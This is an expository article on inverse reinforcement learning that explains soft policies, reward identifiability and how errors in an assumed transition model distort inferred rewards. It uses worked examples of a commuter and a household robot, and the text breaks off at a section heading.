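# Joint estimation of reward and transition dynamics in inverse reinforcement learning

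## Decision processes, soft policies and learning rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number for how desirable each action is in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. But rewards are often hard to write down. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to insert a peg into a hole using camera images. This task needs a complicated reward, but a person can simply demonstrate it. Researchers outside robotics also want to infer goals from behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions labour economists who want to know the preferences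 behind workers' job choices, and health economists who want to know how doctors trade risk against benefit.

To infer goals from behaviour, the learner also needs to know what actions do. A driver who avoids a road may dislike it or may expect a traffic jam on it, and the avoidance alone doesn't show which. Most methods assume the learner already has a model of how actions change the world. Joint estimation instead fits the reward and the model together from the same demonstrations.

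### The decision process

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state s picks an action a and receives a reward R(s,a), and the world moves to a new state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). These probabilities make up the transition model, or dynamics. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away has a weight of 0.9³, or about 73%.

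A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy leaves behind a trajectory: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A set of trajectories makes up the demonstrations, and the demonstrator is whoever produced them, person or machine. Every step of a trajectory involves two random draws, one from the demonstrator's policy and one from the world's transition model, so the probability of the whole thing is a product:

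P(trajectory) = P(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

### Soft values and the soft policy

The textbook agent always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. This is awkward for inference, because a single slip by the demonstrator then has probability zero under the true reward. It is awkward mathematically too: as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, the best action doesn't vary smoothly as the reward changes. The usual repair is to give the agent a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the entropy of its choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. An agent that maximises expected discounted reward plus this bonus obeys three equations, the soft Bellman equations:

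Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The sum in the first equation runs over next states, and the sum in the second over actions. Q(s,a), the soft value of an action, is the immediate reward plus the discounted average soft value of the next state. V(s), the soft value of a state, is a smoothed maximum of the action values. Kang shows that it is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The third equation is the soft policy, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its soft value. Subtracting V(s) makes the probabilities add up to one.

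Q and V are defined in terms of each other, but they can still be computed by applying the first two equations repeatedly, starting from any guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Here is one choice with made-up numbers. A driver picks between a back road and a motorway each morning. Both cost the same in fuel and effort, so R = −1 for each. The back road gets the driver to work on time with probability 0.9, the motorway with probability 0.5. Let the soft value of being on time be 4, that of being late 2, and γ = 0.9. Then:

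Q(back road) = −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2) = 2.42

Q(motorway) = −1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2) = 1.70

V = log(exp 2.42 + exp 1.70) = 2.82

The driver takes the back road with probability exp(2.42 − 2.82), about 67%, and the motorway on the other 33% of mornings. Only the gap between the two soft values matters for this, and here the gap of 0.72 comes entirely from the transition probabilities. A gap twice as large would raise the back road's share to 81%. So the size of the rewards has a meaning in this model: larger rewards go with more consistent behaviour. (Cao and colleagues put an explicit noise parameter into the equations; the version above fixes it at 1.)

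Economists derived the same formulas from dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent always takes the best option but each option's payoff includes a random shock that the observer can't see. Kang proves that the two models give identical soft values and action probabilities when the shocks follow a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution (a standard distribution for extreme values). An observer therefore can't tell from states and actions alone, however many are recorded, whether a demonstrator is randomising or responding to unseen shocks.

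### Working back from actions to rewards

Now turn the driver's problem around. Suppose the reward is unknown and the log has the back road on 75 mornings out of 100. The soft policy reproduces that share when the gap between the soft values is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. The transitions already account for 0.72 of it. The other 0.38 has to come from the reward, so if the back road costs 1, the motorway costs 1.38: the driver apparently dislikes it a little, quite apart from the delays. (This holds the values of being on time and late fixed. In a full problem they depend on the reward as well, and move with it.)

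This is maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the candidate reward under which the observed actions are most probable. Usually the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s,a) = θ · f(s,a), where the features might be distance, tolls or time on motorways. The task is then to find the weights θ that maximise the sum of log π(a|s) over all logged steps. If the transition model is known, the transition terms in the trajectory's probability don't depend on θ, so they don't affect which weights are chosen.

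The slope of this likelihood is the discounted feature totals in the demonstrations minus the totals that the current soft policy would collect on average, so the two totals match at the solution. The algorithm that Gleave and Toyer set out starts with a guess for θ, then repeatedly solves the soft Bellman equations, compares the two totals, and moves θ a small step along the difference. If the demonstrations contain more motorway driving than the current policy produces, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways.

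Gleave and Toyer's proof that maximising likelihood and matching totals are equivalent assumes that the transitions in the demonstrations match the transition model exactly. In a finite sample they never quite do, so the two methods can give different rewards when there are few demonstrations.

The field took about fourteen years to reach this formulation. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. These always include useless ones, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore used linear programming to pick the reward that separates the observed policy from its alternatives as widely as possible. Their method still treats the demonstrator as strictly optimal.

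Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced optimality with a probability distribution over trajectories. Many distributions match the demonstrator's feature totals, and they chose the one with the highest entropy because it assumes as little as possible beyond the data. Each trajectory's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This agrees exactly with the soft policy when transitions are deterministic. The obvious extension to random transitions is to multiply each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions. Gleave and Toyer explain that this is wrong because a lucky trajectory can get a high probability merely because its reward is high, as if the agent could control random outcomes.

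The extended 2008 formula's error can be large enough to make an analyst badly misread a cautious demonstrator. Suppose a safe route is worth 8, while a shortcut has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 0. The formula gives the shortcut a weight of 0.1 × exp(10), about 2,203, and the safe route a weight of exp(8), about 2,981, so it predicts the shortcut more than 40% of the time. The soft policy instead uses the shortcut's average value of 1 and predicts the shortcut about once in 1,100 choices.

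Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by maximising causal entropy instead. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, each conditioned on what the demonstrator could know at the time, and leaves out the randomness of the world. Maximising it while matching feature totals yields the soft policy. In his thesis of the same year, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart tested models of this family on data including more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving.

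In 2014, Bloem and Bambos extended the method to tasks without a fixed end by discounting future entropy along with future reward, and proved that repeatedly applying the soft equations converges, as Herman (2020) recounts in *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems*. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses the maximum entropy principle to choose among the policies that match the data.

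### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even with the transition model known and unlimited data, the demonstrations don't pin down the reward. Take any function Φ(s) that attaches a number to each state, and change the reward to

R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) Φ(s')

This change is called potential shaping. It adds the same amount Φ(s) to V(s) and to Q(s,a) for every action a. The soft policy depends only on Q − V, so it does not change. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of values V(s), exactly one reward produces both. The policy therefore leaves one number per state free in the reward. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the reward has 40 numbers and the policy has only 30 independent probabilities, which leaves 10 numbers free.

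For the driver, let Φ be 1 for being on time and 0 elsewhere. The back road's reward falls from −1 to −1.81 and the motorway's from −1 to −1.45, while the value of being on time rises from 4 to 5. The soft values are still 2.42 for the back road and 1.70 for the motorway, so the driver behaves as before. However, the original reward is the same for both roads, while the shaped reward is higher for the motorway.

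The choice between the original and shaped rewards doesn't matter for imitating the driver on the same roads, but it can matter when the roads change. If a new lane raises the motorway's chance of an on-time arrival to 0.9, and the values of being on time and late stay the same, the original reward predicts that the driver will take the motorway on 50% of mornings, while the shaped reward predicts 59%. Cao and colleagues stress predicting behaviour after the environment changes as the reason to want the demonstrator's actual reward and not just one that fits the demonstrations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which changes to the reward leave various kinds of data unchanged, so that a user can check whether the remaining ambiguity is harmful for a given application.

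Extra information can remove the freedom. Econometricians commonly assume that the reward of one action in each state is known, which fixes Φ. Cao and colleagues show that the reward can generally be determined up to a constant by observing demonstrators who share it act under two sufficiently different transition models, or two discount factors. Both methods assume that the transition probabilities are known.

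### When the transition model is unknown too

The driver's dislike of the motorway, 0.38, is the observed gap minus the part that the transition probabilities explain, so it can't be calculated without those probabilities. The relevant probabilities are the ones the driver believes, because someone who believes that the motorway jams every morning will avoid it whether it does or not.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, turned this into a formal problem. The learner knows the states, the actions and the discount factor, and has a set of demonstrations. From these it must find the reward, the believed transitions that the demonstrator plans with, and the real transitions by which the world responds. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations, leaving out the starting states, is

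Σ log π(a|s) + Σ log P(s'|s,a)

with both sums running over the logged steps. The policy in the first sum depends on the reward and the believed transitions, and the second sum depends on the real transitions alone. Herman and colleagues named the problem, and their gradient method for it, Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics, or SERD. Herman's later thesis adds a fourth unknown, the parameters of the demonstrator's choice rule.

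How closely the two sums are linked depends on how far the demonstrator's believed transitions are assumed to match the real ones. If they can differ freely, the sums separate, and the learner can infer nothing about the demonstrator's beliefs from observed outcomes. If the demonstrator knows the real transitions, the same transition model appears in both sums, so actions and outcomes both provide evidence about it. Herman also allows for intermediate cases, where the two models agree only in some states or differ by a limited amount. When the transitions are unknown, different combinations of rewards and believed transitions can explain the same actions, which adds to the ambiguity from reward shaping.

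Two-stage estimation, the obvious approach, counts how often each action led to each next state, treats the resulting frequencies as the transition model, and then infers the reward as usual. Cao and colleagues point out that this works with unlimited data. A soft policy gives every action some probability, so if every state is reachable from every other, a long enough log contains every state-action pair as often as needed. But the log may have to be very long. An action whose soft value lies 7 below the best one, like the shortcut above, turns up at most about once in 1,100 visits to its state, and estimating where it leads takes many such occurrences. Real logs tend to have poor coverage of the actions that the demonstrator avoids.

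How a learner can address this depends on what the log contains. If the log records only states and the actions taken in them, it is a sample of the demonstrator's policy, and so carries information about the reward and the demonstrator's beliefs about the transitions. If it also records the state that followed each action, those next states are samples of the real transitions, but only for actions the demonstrator took.

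Some logs also contain transitions from other behaviour, such as a robot trying actions at random or a different person doing a different task. These transitions don't show what the demonstrator wants, but they can cover actions that the demonstrator avoided. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Boularias and colleagues designed to work without a transition model, relies on these samples. They can be hard to collect without causing disruption or damage. In Herman's example, a robot learning to move through a crowded hallway may get in people's way or damage something while collecting them.

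## How a wrong transition model distorts the inferred reward

Herman gives the example of a household robot that has to carry things to a couch at the back of a room. A carpet in the middle of the room slows the robot down, so its owner demonstrates a longer but faster path around it. The demonstrations therefore never show the robot driving on the carpet. If the robot assumes that it moves equally fast everywhere, the detour seems slower than the direct path, and the robot wrongly concludes that its owner wants it to stay close to the walls and windows.

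Two-stage estimation failed here because the robot fixed its transition model before inferring the reward. The model was wrong about one part of the room, so the robot had to attribute the detour to the reward. Whether such a mistake matters depends on its size, how much data the learner has about the action in question, and how the learner will use the reward.

### The size of the error

Taking logarithms in the soft policy gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q(s,a) and solving for the reward gives

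R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

Here P is the model that the demonstrator plans with. The robot's owner knows about the carpet, so the believed and real transitions agree. A learner with an estimate P̂ puts P̂ in the last term instead. If the policy and V stay fixed, the inferred reward minus the true reward is

γ Σ (P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)) V(s')

Suppose that a robot at the edge of the carpet crosses it in one step with probability 0.7 and otherwise gets stuck on it. The learner assumes a probability of 0.9, which is correct for bare floor. If the value of being across is 10 higher than the value of being stuck, and γ = 0.9, the error in the inferred reward is 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.9) × 10 = −1.8. The learner therefore puts the reward for crossing 1.8 too low.

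Only the difference between the two values matters, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. For the driver, being on time is worth only 2 more than being late, so the same probability error of 0.2 shifts the inferred reward by 0.36, which is still enough to change the conclusion. The driver seemed to dislike the motorway by 0.38, but if the learner had put the motorway's chance of an on-time arrival at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the inferred dislike would have been 0.02.

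The distorted reward fits the demonstrations perfectly, which makes the error hard to notice. As long as the robot plans with the same wrong 0.9, its two mistakes cancel and it crosses the carpet exactly as often as its owner would want. Its behavior goes wrong when the transition model changes. If the robot drives over the carpet a few times, corrects the 0.9 to 0.7 and keeps the reward, it counts the slowness twice, and its odds of crossing fall to about a sixth of what they should be (exp(1.8) is about 6). If the owner instead takes the carpet away, the owner would cross the middle of the room much more often, but the robot would cross only as often as before.

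A learner that only wants to copy the demonstrator in the same environment doesn't need a transition model. Every choice of V gives a reward that explains the policy, so the learner can set V to zero in every state, which leaves R(s,a) = log π(a|s). For the driver, this gives −0.29 for the back road and −1.39 for the motorway. This reward reproduces the driver's choices under any transition model because it simply restates them. It doesn't show whether the driver takes the motorway less often because of delays or dislike, so the learner can't use it to predict what the driver will do when a new lane opens.

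Holding V fixed also isolates the error at a single action. In practice the learner recomputes V from its own reward and transition model, so a mistake about the carpet changes the value of every state from which the robot might reach it. An error of 1.8 at every step can add up to 1.8/(1 − 0.9) = 18 in V. The simulation lemma bounds this accumulated error, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives a version that is tight down to the constant factors.

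### Why the error is worst where data are missing

Herman and colleagues point out that demonstrations only show desired behaviour in desired states. Recording more demonstrations is a slow way to fill the gaps. Estimating a transition probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 tries of the action. If the values of the two possible next states differ by 10, the typical reward error is still 0.45 after those tries. If the demonstrator picks the action once in 1,100 visits to the state, 100 tries take 110,000 visits.

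Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, analysed how limited knowledge of the demonstrator's policy and of the environment affects the inferred reward. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to tasks with a fixed number of steps. They assume an optimal demonstrator, not a soft one. Their bound on the reward error has one part for the policy and another for the transitions, and the transition part is the formula above with absolute values. The uncertainty about an action's reward shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the action is tried, so halving it takes about four times as many tries.

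The learner has to assume transition probabilities for any action that was never tried. A common fix is smoothing, which adds a small imaginary count to every possible next state. For an untried action, this makes every next state equally likely. Lindner and colleagues' estimator instead divides the recorded counts by the number of tries, or by one if there were none, so an untried action gets probability zero for every next state.

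A robot next to a staircase illustrates the effect of a uniform guess. The learner considers five next states possible: four on the landing, worth 10 each, and the bottom of the stairs, worth 0. A step towards the stairs always ends at the bottom, so its expected next-state value is 0, but the uniform guess makes it 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the inferred reward for the step is too low by 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The learner mistakes avoidance of the fall for an intense dislike of moving in that direction, so a robot with this reward will keep avoiding the step after someone installs a gate.

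The uniform guess can also err the other way, by making a safe step look risky. If the step always led to a state worth 10, but the demonstrator disliked it for some other reason, the learner would underestimate that dislike by 1.8. Smoothing therefore makes it harder for the learner to distinguish an action the demonstrator dislikes from one with bad consequences.

Borrowing estimates from other states can work much better than a uniform guess if the states are alike. A robot that has driven across half of a bare floor can reasonably assume that the other half is the same. This assumption fails in the carpet example.

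More demonstrations of the same kind improve the transition estimates slowly or not at all. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) studied learners limited to a fixed log of data. In their guarantee, the amount of data needed to estimate the transitions is inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest state-action pair that the recorded behaviour visits. Transitions from pairs that the behaviour never visits stay unknown however long the log is, so some two-stage methods since 2023 penalise poorly covered actions.

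### Harmless and harmful errors

A wrong transition model is only one of the mistaken assumptions an inverse reinforcement learning method can make about the demonstrator. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) identified which mistakes a method can tolerate when it has unlimited data. They treat two rewards as equivalent if both rank all policies in the same order, and call a method robust to a mistake if it always finds a reward equivalent to the true one despite it.

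If the demonstrator follows a soft policy, a learner that assumes the wrong noise level can still infer a reward that ranks policies correctly. When the demonstrator's choices are twice as noisy as the learner assumes, the inferred rewards are half as large as the true ones, and halving every reward doesn't change which policies are better. Skalse and Abate proved that the soft model is robust to no other mistake if the inferred reward must rank policies correctly. Wrong transition probabilities and a wrong discount factor both break the guarantee, even if the inferred reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one.

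The 2022 result doesn't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a terrible one. Skalse and Abate guessed that a nearly correct transition model would lead to similar optimal policies, but left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this isn't guaranteed. It measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking), where most pairs of rewards lie near 0.5. It proves that with any error in the transition model, however small, a learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

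Large rewards can cancel under one transition model but not under another. Suppose the reward may depend on the next state, and the learner believes an action leads to state A or B with probability 0.5 each. Adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching A and subtracting 1,000 for B leaves the average unchanged, so the new reward explains the demonstrations equally well. If the real probabilities are 0.501 and 0.499, the change raises the average reward by 2. Adding and subtracting a million instead would raise it by 2,000.

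Skalse and Abate also give a less artificial example. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives +3 for a move straight right, −3 for a move straight left and 0 for any other move. A second gives −3 for a move straight right and +3 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. (These numbers are made up to fit their description.) Under both functions, the expected reward is 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so they produce identical behaviour. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first function makes the agent go right and the second makes it go left.

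Rewards of the form R(s,a) cannot depend on the next state, and Skalse and Abate note in the 2022 paper that their negative results might not hold for restricted rewards. But this restriction isn't enough, because the demonstrations do not determine V. The error γ Σ (P − P̂)V grows in proportion to V, so a learner that picks a reward for which V is huge can still turn a tiny transition error into a huge reward error. Preventing this requires a further assumption that determines V. The econometricians' assumption that one action's reward is known in every state does this, and small errors in the transition model then cause only small errors in the reward. Writing the reward as a weighted sum of a few features often has the same effect.

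This helps to explain why Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They also show that, with continuous actions, an adversary can construct a demonstrator very close to the assumed one whose data lead to a badly wrong reward. But they then assume that only one reward fits the data best, and that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters. Under these assumptions, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most proportional to the error in the transition model.

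With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem's bound on the mismatch between the assumed and actual policies is 1,000 times the transition error. The theorem supports the claim that better models lead to better rewards, but with a constant this large, it is of little use for determining how good a model has to be.

Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators in three small grid worlds, where an agent could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint, and 30% of its moves went in an unintended direction. The demonstrators underestimated this percentage, but the researchers inferred the goal's reward as if the demonstrators knew it. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the demonstrators' beliefs. The same pattern appeared in a spacecraft-landing game with simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power. It also appeared with a policy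 fitted to the play of ten people, who tended not to account properly for gravity.

In each of these tests the learner had to infer only one number, either the goal's reward or the position of the landing pad, so large rewards could hardly cancel each other out. Skalse and Abate (2024) also object that the assumption of a unique best reward fails in most real problems, and that two sets of parameters can be close together and still give opposite rankings of policies. The experiments are good evidence for problems with a few well-chosen features, but not for a reward with a separate number for every state and action.

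Other experimental work has found similar results. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong models of the demonstrator can cause large reward errors, and that the errors shrink as the models improve.

### How accurate the transition model has to be

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, bounded the damage in terms of performance. They compared a learner whose demonstrations come from a world with different transitions with a learner whose demonstrations come from its own world. The first learner's loss in total discounted reward is at most

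γ × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (transition error)

where the transition error is the sum of absolute differences in probability, at whichever state-action pair has the largest sum. Viano and colleagues suggest using the bound to decide how accurate a simulator of the demonstrator's world has to be, which is the question that two-stage estimation raises.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, total discounted reward lies between −10 and 10. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires a transition error below about 0.011, or roughly half a percentage point of misplaced probability. Estimating a 50% chance that precisely takes about 8,000 tries, and the bound requires this precision for every action in every state, so a single untried action can make the guarantee useless. The bound is tight in the worst case, but in most problems the same transition error probably causes a smaller loss.

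A rougher but often more useful check is to multiply the standard error of each estimated probability by γ and by the difference between the successor values, then compare the result with the reward difference of interest. The driver's log of 100 mornings has 25 on the motorway. If the true chance of arriving on time by motorway is 0.5, its estimate has a standard error of 0.1, which gives a reward error of 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.18. The driver's choices are also a sample, and a 75–25 split over 100 mornings gives the log-odds a larger standard error, 0.23. The inferred dislike of 0.38 isn't well established, mainly because of this uncertainty about the choices. A longer log would reduce both errors, and two-stage estimation is good enough here.

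When econometricians compute confidence intervals for inferred rewards, they also face errors in the estimated policy and in the terms that depend on transitions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) requires control over both kinds of error.

The owner never crosses the carpet, however, so even a thousand more demonstrations would give the robot no data on what happens there.

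### Methods that avoid a transition model

Some methods avoid the problem by not estimating the transitions. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) requires trajectories recorded under a known policy, such as one that acts randomly, in addition to the demonstrations. It finds the distribution over trajectories that is closest to a baseline while still matching the demonstrator's feature totals. Under this distribution, each trajectory's probability is proportional to its baseline probability times the exponential of its total reward.

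The method finds the average feature totals under a candidate reward by reweighting the recorded trajectories. Each trajectory's weight is its probability under the candidate distribution divided by its probability under the recording policy. Both contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel, so the learner only needs the action probabilities and the features.

But the recording policy has to reach the relevant states. With four actions per step, a random policy follows a particular ten-step route about once in a million attempts. The weights also overrate risky shortcuts, as the extended 2008 formula does.

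Klein, Geist and colleagues proposed structured classification for inverse reinforcement learning (SCIRL) in 2012. For each state and action, SCIRL estimates the discounted feature totals the agent would accumulate by taking that action and then behaving like the demonstrator. The action's value is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its reward weight. SCIRL uses these values as scores in a classifier trained to predict the demonstrator's actions, and the learned weights are the reward weights. This avoids solving the decision process again for every candidate reward.

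But SCIRL also needs feature totals for the actions that the demonstrator didn't take, and those depend on where the actions lead. If the log contains only demonstrations, SCIRL has to estimate these totals with a heuristic, such as assuming that any other action only causes a one-step delay. For the carpet, such a heuristic might be nearly right or badly wrong, and we can't tell which from the log. Herman and colleagues made this criticism of model-free methods generally in 2016, arguing that without a simulator or access to the environment, these methods either ignore unobserved states and actions or tend to generalise wrongly from heuristics.

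Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018) relies on access to the environment. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, then uses the classifier's output to reward the learner for steps that resemble the demonstrator's. The learner acts in the environment, the classifier trains on the new steps, and the cycle repeats. The classifier's score has a separate term for potential shaping, so that the remaining reward is more likely to work after the transitions change. The proof that the method recovers the true reward assumes deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) puts an estimated transition model into the shaping term, and its bound on lost performance then depends on that model's accuracy.

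With the adversarial method, the robot would drive over the carpet during practice and slow down there. This would supply the data that the demonstrations lack, provided the owner can tolerate a robot that is still learning.

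## How observed choices reveal transitions that were never recorded

The robot can learn something about the carpet without driving over it. If its owner cares only about delivery time but still goes the long way round, the owner must expect the carpet to be slow. The demonstrations contain no transitions on the carpet, but the owner's choice to avoid it depends on where crossing would lead. As far as Herman knows, Phatak and colleagues were the first to use this idea, estimating a system's transitions from demonstrations whose reward they already knew.

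### The log-odds identity

Under the soft policy, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Subtracting the same equation for another action b removes V(s) and leaves Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) on the right. Writing out both soft values then gives

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = R(s,a) − R(s,b) + γ[Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s') − Σ P(s'|s,b)V(s')]

The left side is the log odds of choosing a over b, which the learner can estimate by counting choices. P is the model the demonstrator plans with. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the log odds as the first step in working back from a policy, and point out that the log odds determine only differences between soft values.

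Suppose the learner knows the two rewards, the values of the next states and where a leads. The only unknown is then the last sum, the expected value of the state that b leads to. The less often the demonstrator chooses b, the lower this value must be, and the learner can calculate it without any recorded outcomes of b.

The driver's log can be read this way. The log odds of the back road were 1.10. Suppose that being on time is still worth 4, being late is worth 2, and the back road has a 90% chance of an on-time arrival, but that the two roads now cost the same. The expected value after taking the back road is 3.8. If x is the expected value after taking the motorway, then 1.10 = 0.9 × (3.8 − x), so x = 2.58. On these assumptions, the driver believes that the motorway is on time with probability (2.58 − 2)/2, or 29%. Earlier, the same log implied a dislike of 0.38, because the learner took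 the motorway's probability to be 50% and solved for the reward.

### A two-state example with a known reward

The driver's calculation took the values of being on time and being late as given. Usually the learner has to work out V as well, and V depends on where every action leads, including b. A small example shows that this isn't circular, even though it looks that way.

Herman uses a process with two states. In state 1, the agent chooses between a and b, and either action can move it to state 2 or leave it in state 1. State 2 has only one action, which keeps the agent there. Action a leads to state 2 with probability 2/3, and the log contains no outcomes of b. Herman uses the example to show what happens when the reward is unknown. Here the learner knows that the reward is −1 for each step in state 1 and +1 for each step in state 2. Herman's demonstrator always chooses a, but the demonstrator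 here follows a soft policy with γ = 0.9 and chooses a with probability 0.6641.

State 2 has a single action, so its soft value is just its discounted reward:

V(2) = 1 + 0.9 × V(2), so V(2) = 10

The soft value of a contains one unknown, V(1):

Q(1,a) = −1 + 0.9 × (2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × V(1)) = 5 + 0.3 × V(1)

The share of a supplies the missing equation, because log π(a|1) = Q(1,a) − V(1):

log 0.6641 = −0.409 = 5 − 0.7 × V(1), so V(1) = 7.73

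V(2) − V(1) = 2.27

These steps used only action a. Both actions have the same reward in state 1, so the rewards cancel in the log odds, and only the difference in transition probabilities remains:

log(0.6641/0.3359) = 0.682 = 0.9 × (2/3 − P(2|1,b)) × 2.27

2/3 − P(2|1,b) = 0.682/2.04 = 0.33, so P(2|1,b) = 1/3

Solving the problem forwards confirms the answer. With P(2|1,b) = 1/3 and V(1) = 7.73, the soft values are 7.32 for a and 6.64 for b. Their smoothed maximum is log(exp 7.32 + exp 6.64) = 7.73, which matches V(1). The demonstrator chooses a with probability exp(7.32 − 7.73), about 66%. A two-stage learner that smoothed its counts would have set P(2|1,b) to 1/2.

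The method also works in larger problems. Suppose that in every state the learner knows the reward and the transitions of one action, a. Rearranging the earlier formula for the reward gives one equation per state:

V(s) = R(s,a) − log π(a|s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s')

These equations are linear in V, and the other actions affect them only through the observed share of a. Once the learner has solved them, the expected value after any other action b is

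Σ P(s'|s,b)V(s') = (V(s) + log π(b|s) − R(s,b)) / γ

An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, use a version of this step to estimate people's beliefs from their choices.

### How many choices it takes

The share of 66.4% would be an estimate. With 100 choices, its standard error is √(0.664 × 0.336/100), or 0.047, and the log odds have a standard error of 0.21. Carrying the error through the whole calculation, including V(1), gives a standard error of about 0.09 for P(2|1,b). In this example the choices are nearly as informative as the outcomes, since the demonstrator would choose b about 34 times in 100, and recording where those tries led would give a standard error of 0.08.

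Observed choices can reveal far more about transitions when the possible next states differ more in value. If the learner knows the rewards and values, the error in the transition probability is the error in the log odds divided by γ times the difference between the two next-state values. For a rare action, the standard error of the log odds is roughly one over the square root of the number of times the demonstrator chose it. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and being across a carpet is worth 10 more than being stuck on it. If the demonstrator chose to cross five times in a long log, the error in the crossing probability would be about 1/√5 divided by 9, or 0.05. Reaching that precision by recording outcomes takes about 100 crossings.

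This precision depends heavily on the soft policy being right. If the owner's choices are twice as noisy as the learner assumes, the real gap between the soft values is twice the gap the learner infers. Recorded outcomes, by contrast, don't depend on any model of how the owner chooses.

Large differences in reward make a rare choice informative but also hard to observe. Multiplying the rewards in the two-state example by ten, to −10 and +10, raises the log odds to about 8.6, so the demonstrator chooses b about once in 5,300 visits. A record of 100 choices will almost certainly not include b, in which case the estimated log odds are infinite.

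If an action is missing from 100 independent choices, its probability is below about 3% with 95% confidence, so the log odds against it are at least 3.5. With the larger rewards, a log of 100 choices without b therefore still limits P(2|1,b) to at most about 0.53. With the original rewards, the absence of b would be evidence against the model itself, because the model predicts that b would attract about 17% of the choices even if it never led to state 2.

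A strictly optimal demonstrator provides even less information. If it always chooses a, the learner knows only that Q(1,a) is at least as large as Q(1,b). Since state 2 is better, P(2|1,b) must then be at most 2/3, and every value from 0 to 2/3 fits equally well. More demonstrations don't narrow the range. A soft demonstrator that sometimes chooses b gives an equation for the expected value of b's outcomes rather than an inequality.

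In the carpet example, an inequality may be enough to correct the robot's mistake. If the owner only wants fast deliveries, the detour implies that the carpet is slower than the bare floor, so the robot has no reason to infer a preference for walls and windows. But the detour doesn't show how slow the carpet is, so the robot can't predict whether the owner would cross it if a blockage made the detour longer.

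### More than two possible next states

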